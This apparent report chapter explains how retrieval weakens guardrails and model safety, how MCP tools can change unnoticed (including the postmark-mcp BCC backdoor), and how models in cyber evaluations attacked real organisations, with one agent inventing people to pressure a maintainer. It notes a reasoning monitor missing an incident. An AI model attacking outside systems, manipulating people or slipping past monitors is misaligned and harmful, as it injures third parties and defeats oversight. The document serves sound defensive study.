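The researchers also tested the guardrails as checks on answers, keeping each answer the same and changing only whether the guardrail saw the passages with the user's request. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average (range 5% to 15%). Of the 150 flips the researchers labelled by hand, 64% were for the worse. Because the answers were identical, these flips can't be explained by documents making the model's own answers less safe, which they can also do.

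The invented application above received 1,000 disallowed requests and missed 50 of them under the strict threshold. Suppose the averages apply to it, so that retrieval flips 10.9% of those verdicts and 72% of the flips are for the worse. The guardrail would then miss about 78 requests it used to catch and catch about 31 it used to miss, raising the total missed from 50 to about 97. Adding harmless documents would therefore increase misses almost as much as lowering detection from 95% to 90%, even with the threshold unchanged. This estimate is rough because the five guardrails differed widely.

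Most of the effect came from the first document, and adding more made little difference. Even randomly chosen passages flipped verdicts. On 1,569 harmless requests that look suspicious, a third of the flips made the verdict worse and the rest corrected false alarms. She and colleagues suggest that encyclopaedic text pushes the guardrails towards "safe" verdicts, which helps with harmless requests but makes them miss harmful ones. A developer who measured only complaints about mistaken blocks could therefore conclude that retrieval had improved the guardrail.

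The results also depended on whether the guardrail was checking requests or answers, and on which model wrote the answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail for requests but the least stable for answers. Answers written by Google's Gemma-7B produced the fewest flips in two of the Llama Guards and the most in GPT-oss-20B. Replacing the model that writes the answers can therefore make an unchanged guardrail more or less reliable.

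Simple fixes had little effect. More reasoning effort reduced flips in GPT-oss-120B by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. The researchers also rewrote the prompts to tell the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents. This reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails that checked requests, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

The study used fairly small, openly available guardrails and one collection of documents, so its rates may not apply to the classifiers around Fable or Astra. A developer can avoid this problem by having the harness send the guardrail only the user's request and the answer. But the guardrail then can't detect harmful instructions inside the documents, so the application needs a separate check for those.

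## Adding document retrieval: safe models with safe documents

Retrieved documents can change the model's own answers as well as a guardrail's decisions. Developers usually add retrieval to make an application more reliable, since a model that works from trusted documents invents fewer facts and can use information newer than its training data. But experiments since 2025 have found that retrieval makes many models give harmful answers more often, even when nobody has planted anything dangerous among the documents. Results differ on how much this effect depends on what the documents contain.

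### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories of risk, such as malware, fraud and unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the five passages from English Wikipedia that best matched the question's wording. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

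Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when given the passages. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers also spread from 7 of the 16 categories, mainly legal advice, malware and financial advice, to all 16, including misinformation, adult content and political campaigning.

An and colleagues had two models check whether any of the retrieved passages contained a harmful answer to the question. They counted a set of five passages as unsafe if both models flagged the same passage. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, mostly because they described famous malware in enough detail to help someone write more. The table gives the share of unsafe answers with no documents, with safe sets and with unsafe sets.

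| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
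| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents did more damage per question, but they were rare. Llama-3-8B's overall rate is the average of its two rates with documents, weighted by how often each kind of set came up:

94.7% × 7.9% + 5.3% × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe documents therefore accompanied 7.5 of those 9.2 points, or about 82% of the unsafe answers. If a developer removed every unsafe passage and the model then answered the affected questions as safely as the others, the rate would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%, which is still 26 times the rate without documents. The documents don't fully explain the 31.5% either, because the unsafe sets mostly came with questions about malware, one of the model's weakest categories even before documents were added.

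Zephyr hardly changed because it was already very unsafe. Gemma-7B seems to have become slightly safer with safe documents, but this was a side effect of being bad at finding answers in them. When the researchers gave the models 445 harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers, Gemma got only 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, often with a response that the passages held nothing relevant. Every other model got at least 63% right and refused less than 5%. A developer who replaced Gemma with a version better at finding answers could lose this apparent safety along with the useless refusals.

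### How a safe passage leads to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues examined a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when the retrieved documents were safe. In some, the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage about police tracking fleeing cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to get away. It also turned a passage on why people deny climate change, and how to counter them, into a speech promoting denial. In other answers, the model added dangerous details that weren't in the passages, though its instructions were to use only the passages.

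The model must have learned those details in training, yet it had refused to give them when it had no documents. The researchers suspect that this is because retrieval changes the task. Developers mostly do safety training without documents, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests that come without them. With retrieval, its task is to gather relevant facts from sources, and a harmful request may no longer look like the ones it learned to refuse. Once it starts to answer, it adds details from its training to be helpful. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

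The comparison also changed two layers at once, because the prompt had to change along with the documents. The prompt instructed the model to use only its own knowledge when there were no documents, and only the passages when there were. In a third setting, the prompt allowed both sources, and the rates were nearly the same as with passages only. So the ban on outside knowledge made little difference, but the experiment doesn't show how the retrieval prompt would have worked with irrelevant passages.

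Retrieving more passages tended to raise the unsafe rate, but even one was enough to change the models' behaviour, so a developer can't avoid the problem by retrieving fewer.

Retrieval made one kind of attack less effective. The researchers used automated methods to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer a harmful question when added to the question. Most strings found without documents stopped working once the model received passages. A new search with five passages in place found strings that worked well with those passages. But in actual use, the strings became part of the search query and changed which passages were retrieved, so they often failed. A team that reran its old jailbreak tests after adding retrieval might therefore see an improvement, even though the application had become more likely to answer the same harmful questions asked plainly.

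### Separating the answer from the topic

A passage can contain the harmful answer, discuss the same subject without giving the answer, or be unrelated. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these cases in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They skipped the search step and supplied the documents directly, so a model couldn't look safe just because a poor search engine had missed the harmful document.

They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and tested five open models on 346 of them. Each model got every question in four conditions: without documents, with an article containing at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer, and with random harmless articles. For a question about a bomb, the on-topic articles might include one on blast walls, and the random ones might cover arboretums or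 the effect of climate change on birds. The three conditions with documents used the same prompt, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the earlier one.

One of their measures was whether an answer contained the specific information requested. Claude Opus 4.7 judged this by comparing each answer with a reference.

| Answers containing the information sought | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
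|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety classifiers judged harm separately from these rates. They flagged fewer answers, partly because some answers described historical events or included a disclaimer about educational use. But the harm ratings were also highest in every model when an article contained the answer, and they were lowest with random articles. With on-topic articles, harm in Gemma, Llama and Ministral was no higher than without documents. It was slightly higher in Phi, though still low, and clearly higher in Qwen.

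Qwen's answers fit the idea that a related document can lead a model to reveal knowledge it would otherwise withhold. Asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With on-topic articles, it noted that they didn't contain the information, then described a method anyway. With random articles, it noted the same thing but gave no method. Qwen gave the specific answer in the reference only slightly more often with on-topic articles (17.3%) than without documents (15.9%), so much of the extra harm probably came from other dangerous details.

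The good results with random articles are less reassuring than they look, because the models refused more often when they couldn't find the information, not because they recognised a dangerous request. Without documents, Phi declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the subject was harmful, but when given articles on gardening, it declined because they didn't mention the book the question referred to. If a developer later changed the prompt to let the model use its own knowledge, these refusals would probably become rarer.

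The evidence still supports the earlier findings that a model that is safe without documents may not be safe with them, and that a respectable collection such as Wikipedia can supply harmful answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that longer input alone can't explain the increase in harm, since adding random articles also lengthened the input, but harm fell. The claim that safe documents make safe models unsafe is weaker as a general rule, because it clearly held for only one of these five models.

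Some of the disagreement may come from what each study counted as safe. An and colleagues called a passage unsafe only if both judges flagged it, so some passages with partial answers may have been counted as safe. The newer benchmark put partial and full answers in the same condition, and partial answers made up 42% of its cases. It also left out requests to write harmful content, such as a speech denying climate change, where a model can most easily put a harmless passage to bad use. The two studies had no models in common, so newer training may also explain part of the difference.

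### Comparing the judges

There were too many answers for people to grade, so each study relied on other models. An and colleagues used one classifier, which agreed with a second on 85% of answers. The remaining 15% is larger than the 8.9-point rise in Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. The same classifier graded answers with and without retrieval, but retrieval produces more summaries that touch on dangerous subjects, which are harder to grade than outright refusals. Errors could therefore have made the rise look larger or smaller than it was. The classifier received only the question and the answer, so the retrieved passages couldn't affect its grades as they affect the decisions of some guardrails.

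The newer benchmark used three classifiers, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and counted an answer as harmful if at least two flagged it. Agreement between the classifiers was moderate to substantial. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other, while ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

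| Answers flagged as harmful | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |

The totals are close, but a developer who used only ShieldGemma would conclude that the models almost never helped with fraud, because its four policies cover only dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material. All three judges showed broadly the same trends across the document conditions, so the conclusions about the conditions are more reliable than any single rate. The choice of judge matters much more for the separate rates in a risk profile.

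### Fetched pages and pages that warn against the act

An application can paste a web page into the prompt, or give the model the page's address and a tool for fetching it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested both methods with the same page text. It gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, along with real web pages on the same subjects. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

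| Average harm score (1–5) | No page | Page pasted in | Page fetched by tool | Fetched page that warns against the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 3.22 | 2.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 3.07 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.32 |
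| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.25 |

The average harm score was higher when the model fetched the page (2.66) than when the page was pasted in (2.47). The difference was statistically significant in five models. The other three, Qwen2.5-32B, Granite and Llama, had slightly lower harm scores with the fetched page, but not significantly. Llama's score is hard to interpret because, once it had the page, nearly half of its outputs were further tool calls rather than answers.

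Adding the tool also meant adding instructions to the system prompt to fetch the page first and then use it to answer the request, which could explain some of the difference. Nawal and colleagues think there is another cause: a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. To test this, they kept the tool and its instructions but had the user ask for the page in one message and make the harmful request in the next. The average fell to 2.44, about the same as for a pasted page, so the instructions alone can't explain the higher score. Adding a harmless exchange before the request, without moving the fetch, produced only about a third of the drop.

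More surprisingly, pages that oppose the harmful act, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. The paper calls this a 25% increase, but the scale starts at 1, so the 0.45-point difference is a better guide. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it fetched a fire warden's page about evacuating a building after one. It then wrote the threat and added a note that such threats are illegal.

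The effect was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. It was positive but uncertain in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama, and Gemma scored slightly lower with a warning page than without one. These results mostly agree with Indira Saravanan and Fraser's for the three models that appear in both studies. In both studies, Qwen2.5-7B clearly became more harmful when given documents that didn't supply the answer, but Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did not. However, pages that discussed an act without strongly opposing it did raise Gemma's score, to 2.42, and Llama's, to 2.15.

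The page's subject seems to matter more than its message. When the researchers replaced the warning pages with unrelated ones, the average dropped to 1.70, slightly below the score with no page. They also took 50 requests on which a warning page had made Qwen2.5-7B's answer more harmful, and measured how likely the model was to open its reply with the words of a refusal. The probability was 83% with no page and 18% with the warning page. It rose back to 65% when GPT-4o replaced the page's dangerous terms with neutral placeholders but kept the warnings. The researchers picked cases where the effect had occurred, so the usual effect is smaller. But the results fit the evidence from rounded weights that small changes can alter a refusal by changing its first few words.

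Filtering documents is a poor defence if harmless ones can cause harm. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly supplied what the harmful request asked for, and 18.8% of the pages that opposed it. When given the request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. The share of pairs flagged fell from 86.1% to 35.0% when a neutral request to summarise the page replaced the harmful one, so the result depended mainly on the request. An attacker could get past such a check by first making an innocent request for a page and then making the harmful request in a later turn, unless the check runs again at each turn.

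### From a plain model to a retrieval agent

In the experiments above, the researchers chose or fetched the documents in a fixed way. A retrieval agent decides whether to search and what to search for. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared plain models with agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. It tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

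With retrieval, refusals fell for every model on both of the paper's tests of harmful requests. On one test, Qwen2.5-3B refused 90% of requests without retrieval, 62% with Wikipedia and 67% with a web agent. GPT-4o-mini refused 75%, 68% and 57%. Adding any retrieval had a far more consistent effect than moving from Wikipedia to the web. That move made only a small difference, and it raised refusals for some models and lowered them for others. The paper still concludes that wider access makes agents progressively less safe.

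Retrieval also increased harm involving social stereotypes, a category that tests of dangerous requests don't cover. On a stereotype test where 5 is the best score, Gemma3-4B's average fell from 4.83 to 2.22 with Wikipedia retrieval. On the same test, Llama-3.2-3B refused 50% of prompts with Wikipedia retrieval, while a version without retrieval, whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals, refused 74%. Adding a search tool can therefore weaken refusals more than deliberately trying to remove them, at least for some prompts.

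A safety prompt helped but seldom restored the original level of safety. Yu and colleagues told the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. This raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate with the web agent from 57% to 73%, close to the plain model's 75%. But on the other test of harmful requests, its refusal rate with Wikipedia fell from 85% to 76%, though the margins of error overlap.

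The paper also claims that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B, a single document caused most of the change, and retrieving ten documents at each of four search steps added little. An improved search method, which found the right documents 49.7% of the time instead of 16.8%, didn't make the agent less safe and sometimes made it slightly safer. The amount of text and the precision of the search may therefore matter little. But none of these tests used deliberately irrelevant documents, and even a poor search usually returns something on the right subject. So the results are compatible with the other studies, in which the subject mattered a great deal and random or unrelated documents removed the effect.

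The harm appeared only with harmful or biased prompts. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama-3.2-3B scored about the same with web access as without it. A developer who tested the new search feature only on ordinary customers' questions would see better answers and no loss of safety.

### Whether the safest model stays the safest

Models' safety rankings without documents carry over fairly well when documents are added, but not well enough for a developer to choose a model by those rankings alone. In An and colleagues' study, the three least safe models without documents were also the three least safe with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the safest both times. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which moved from sixth safest to second safest because it often failed to find the answer. In the newer benchmark, Phi was the safest model and Llama the second safest, with or without documents. Qwen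 was third safest of five without documents but last with on-topic articles and with articles that contained the answer.

The ranking shows little about the size of the gaps, however. Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without documents. With documents, the rates were 9.2% for Llama and, by the same weighted average as before, 1.0% for Claude. A team that replaced Claude with Llama and tested both only without documents would find no difference in the overall rate. Compared with Claude without documents, changing the model and adding retrieval together raise the rate by 8.9 percentage points. Of these, 8.2 points (9.2 − 0.3 − 1.0 + 0.3) are the interaction contrast, the part of the increase that comes from combining the two changes.

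Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. In the commercial models that other researchers tested, the effects ranged from large to barely measurable. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were unsafe rose from 3.6% to about 13% with Wikipedia passages. Warning pages raised the harm score in all six closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Separating the fetch from the harmful request made five of the six safer but raised DeepSeek-V3's harm score by 0.37 points. Yu and colleagues found that larger Gemma models were generally safer, across sizes from 1 to 27 billion weights, but that all of them became less safe when they were made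 into agents.

These models are older than the ones many applications now use, so a developer can rely on the method more than the numbers. The kitchen-appliance shop could ask its assistant the same harmful questions with no documents, with its real search results, with manuals on the same subject that lack the answer, and with unrelated pages. Suppose it sells microwave ovens and its repair manuals warn customers never to open the casing. If a customer asks how to run an oven with the door open, the model alone might refuse, but give instructions once the search has fetched the warning. The shop would have to repeat the test when it adds a new set of manuals, even if the model and prompt haven't changed.

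## Tools and network access: an altered email connector and test environments left online

Tools let a model act, whereas retrieval gives it more text to read. A developer who adds a tool depends on the people who write its code and configure its network. In 2025, someone working on the code of an email connector added a line that exposed private emails. In 2026, others left test environments connected to the internet, and models used the connection to attack real organisations.

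### How an application connects to a tool

Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and can run on the developer's machine or a vendor's. The application's harness contains a client that communicates with the server.

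Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a model uses tools on a server. The client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The harness adds these to the model's input. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, which the client forwards to the server. The server then runs its own code and returns a result for the model to read.

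Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop's email tool has the description "Send an email to a customer" and accepts an address, a subject and a message. The model receives that description and, after a call, a short result such as "sent", but never the code that sends the email.

People can therefore change three things about the tool separately:

- **What it does.** The server's owner can rewrite the code and leave the name and description alone.
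- **What it can reach.** An administrator can open a network connection or issue a password that gives the same code access to more systems.
- **How its owner describes it to the model.** If the description becomes "Send an email to anyone who may need to know", the model may write to more people, though the code is the same.

Any of these changes can happen without a new approval. The current version of the protocol, from July 2026, allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that the server notify subscribed clients when the list changes. New code behind an unchanged entry need not trigger a notice, because the notice is only about the list. The list can also depend on the caller's credentials, so a tester with an administrator's account may be testing different tools from the ones the application uses for customers.

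The rules on consent are also weaker than they first appear. An overview of the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires applications to get a user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but the detailed page on tools only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call. The protocol can't enforce consent itself, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes. In its guidance on MCP, the US National Security Agency lists weaknesses including poor approval workflows and limited audit logs.

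Some applications may ask for confirmation only when a tool looks risky. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes a client that automatically approves a tool labelled read-only but asks the user about one labelled destructive. The server supplies these labels, so its owner could avoid the confirmation step by relabelling a destructive tool as read-only. The protocol tells clients to distrust labels from servers they don't trust, but this works only while the servers they do trust remain trustworthy.

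### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers email for other businesses. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a server that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, was secretly copying every message to its publisher. The publisher had no connection with Postmark, which says it had not released its own MCP server on npm, the public registry where developers found this one. According to Koi, the publisher had taken the code of Postmark's real server from another site and reused its name.

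The first 15 versions of the email connector worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the publisher's address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of every outgoing email. The copied messages could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

If the shop had used this server, its application would have disclosed no emails to a stranger before the update and all of them afterwards. The model, the prompt and the tool's permissions would have stayed the same. The model would still have written the right confirmation to the right customer, called the right tool and received the usual result. Testing the model's replies, on any number of requests, could not have revealed the change because the replies would have been the same too.

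Asking the user to approve each email wouldn't have helped either. The protocol recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call, but these inputs were correct, and the server added the hidden address afterwards. The customer couldn't have noticed, because recipients don't see blind copies. To find the problem, a tester would have had to read the new code or compare the email the server sent with the inputs the model supplied.

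Koi, whose researchers examined the package, places the line that added the blind copy in the server's code and says the model couldn't detect the extra field. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* is less reliable here. It says the line "told agents" to add the blind copy. If that were right, the instruction would have been in the model's input, and a tester might have seen the model add an unexpected recipient.

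The number of victims is much less certain than the change. Koi started from about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. It then guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Only the download figure was measured, and one organisation can download a package many times. If 5% were in active use, the same method would give 75 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the figure of 300 but derives it from 20% of 15,000 users, which is 3,000.

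Accounts also differ on how long the harmless versions had been available. Koi writes of months but gives no upload dates. Postmark says only that the publisher built trust over 15 versions, which could have been released in a few days. The length of time matters to developers who treat a package's clean record as evidence of safety. The copying may have been discovered quickly. The Stack dates the update to 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine dates Koi's report to 25 September.

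The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. But installed copies kept working, so affected developers still had to remove the server and replace any passwords that had passed through it.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

In a series of cybersecurity tests, the tools worked normally but could reach more than the testers believed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The exercise required each model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The contractor Irregular had built the test environments.

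The test environments had a live internet connection, although Anthropic had assumed they had none and had told the models so in its prompts. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

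On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

The prompt's statement that there was no internet access would have been true and harmless in a sealed environment, but with a live connection it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first largely accepted this explanation, but concluded in its September analysis that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made that evidence clearer, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. So the false statement was probably only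 part of the cause, and its importance differed between models.

Anthropic had also switched off the cyber safeguards it normally applies to released models, to measure what the models could do. That choice was reasonable only if the environment was sealed. Anthropic later found that the classifiers from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. A separate monitor of the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. A guardrail that relies on the model's account of events can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

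Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one exercise came to involve a real company. Its engineers invented a company name, and their background check missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model internal addresses for the simulated target. Most runs stayed on those addresses, but a handful went to the real site. Irregular also notes that someone can register a matching website after an exercise is built. Because an environment can become more dangerous this way without anyone editing it, Irregular wants to recheck names before each run.

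Other companies used the same contractor. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. In Meta's case, the testers expected the environment to be isolated, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the live internet, and the model broke into an outside system. A case involving Google's Gemini became public after Irregular had published its account. Irregular says the disclosures its customers had made before that account all concerned the same underlying issue in a single test scenario. One supplier's error had entered several companies' configurations, much as a fault at the shop's payment company could affect every shop that uses it.

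Watching the models was an inefficient way to find this error. Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that average rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of producing an incident, though the chance was higher in the affected exercises. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine could have revealed the live connection before any model ran. Anthropic lists checking all internet paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

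The shop could make a similar mistake if its developer tested the refund tool in an environment labelled "test" that still used the live payment account. The model's replies would look the same as they would with a test account, but each successful test would pay out real money.

### AISI's 122 runs with the internet on

The UK's AISI had a related incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download the software they needed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had also switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers.

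AISI had judged this arrangement acceptable for earlier models and did not expect agents to use the connection against real people. But nothing limited the agents to downloads, and no monitor was watching the runs in real time. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI detected unusual traffic, stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and has found no resulting real-world harm.

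Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. That means agents crossed the line in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in 1 of 35 runs with Sol, or 3%. With no connection, neither model could have acted on the live internet, so both rates would have been zero:

| Runs with unsanctioned actions online | No internet access | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% (by definition) | 3% |
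| Claude Mythos 5 | 0% (by definition) | 21% |

The interaction contrast is 21 − 0 − 3 + 0, or about 18 percentage points. A developer who approved internet access after testing it with Sol would have badly underestimated the risk with Mythos 5. AISI acknowledges that it similarly did not revisit its own decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

The percentages are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents and left accounts for them to reuse, and later agents found and used these. Internet access let information from one run reach later ones, much as web search brought Grok's old posts into a new model's input. Treating such runs as independent can overstate how many times the behaviour arose on its own.

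In some runs, the task description was also misconfigured, which made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted limits. This may have encouraged the agent to go outside them, but some agents did so even with the correct instructions.

A later experiment gives better evidence that the choice of model mattered. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% under similar conditions. The researchers chose a run in which Mythos 5 had already attacked, so the 83% is not its rate in ordinary tests.

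### Which checks suit which change

Developers have four common checks for tools. Each helps with some changes and does little about others.

| Check | New code | Wider reach | New description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps out an unreviewed update | No effect | Keeps out text that arrives with an update |
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Removes access that the tool doesn't need | Limits what a mistaken call can do |
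| Outbound network limits | Block unlisted destinations | Block unlisted destinations | No effect on the model's choice of tool |
| Renewed approval | Helps only if someone notices the new code | Helps only if network settings count as a change | Helps if the client compares the old and new text |

Pinning means installing one exact version of a tool and not updating it until someone has reviewed the new version. A developer who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies. But pinning doesn't work when the vendor runs the server, because the vendor can replace the code without the customer doing anything. The server may report its version, but the Model Context Protocol documentation warns that this information is unverified and unsuitable for security decisions. Pinning also delays security fixes, and a developer who pinned 1.0.16 would have kept the harmful line.

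Least privilege means giving a tool only the access it needs for its job. It would keep an email tool out of the payment system, but postmark-mcp misused the permission it needed, which was to send email. The shop could let its assistant write only to the address on a customer's order. The email service would have to enforce this rule, because a harness that checked the model's inputs would miss an address that the server added later. Permissions that are safe individually can also become dangerous when chained together.

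Outbound network limits restrict the destinations a program can contact. A working block on outside traffic would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the hidden copies left as ordinary emails through the service the tool needed. A list of permitted destinations can also be too broad. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) attributes an incident in a test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to an overly permissive list. In AISI's test, a list that allowed agents to download from GitHub might also have allowed them to post there. A capable model may also get around the limit, as OpenAI's models did in July when they exploited an unknown flaw to reach a system with internet access.

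AISI is adding finer network limits to its cyber tests, along with live monitoring that can block actions. It also intends to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Asking for approval again is the best safeguard against a changed tool description. The client can store the text that a person approved and ask again if a word or label differs. This matters because the model reads the description much as it reads the prompt, and Cartagena and Teixeira's short paragraph about tools in the prompt led most models to make more forbidden calls. But this check can't detect new code behind the same text, and people who receive many requests may approve them without reading.

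The shop should also review what its tools can do whenever it replaces the model, even if the tools haven't changed, because a refund limit that suits the current model may not suit the next one.

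## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes around an unchanged model

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it had become worse. The tool lets a model read a project's files, edit them and run commands over many turns. Although the complaints were about quality rather than harm, the case is useful for studying risk because Anthropic's post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), describes the causes in unusual detail. Anthropic found three causes, all in the runtime settings and the system prompt, none of which altered a model's weights.

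### Less reasoning by default

Claude models can reason in writing before they act, and an effort setting controls how much they reason. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Anthropic told users in the product that they could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April and now calls the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

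Effort also affects what an agent does. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort can use more of their reasoning to look things up, check results and recover from errors. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers eight models and four benchmarks, reports that higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but models still failed some tasks that they had solved at lower effort. As with the model upgrades that Xu and Wu tested, the average can hide larger changes on particular tasks.

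### How the caching change removed the model's reasons

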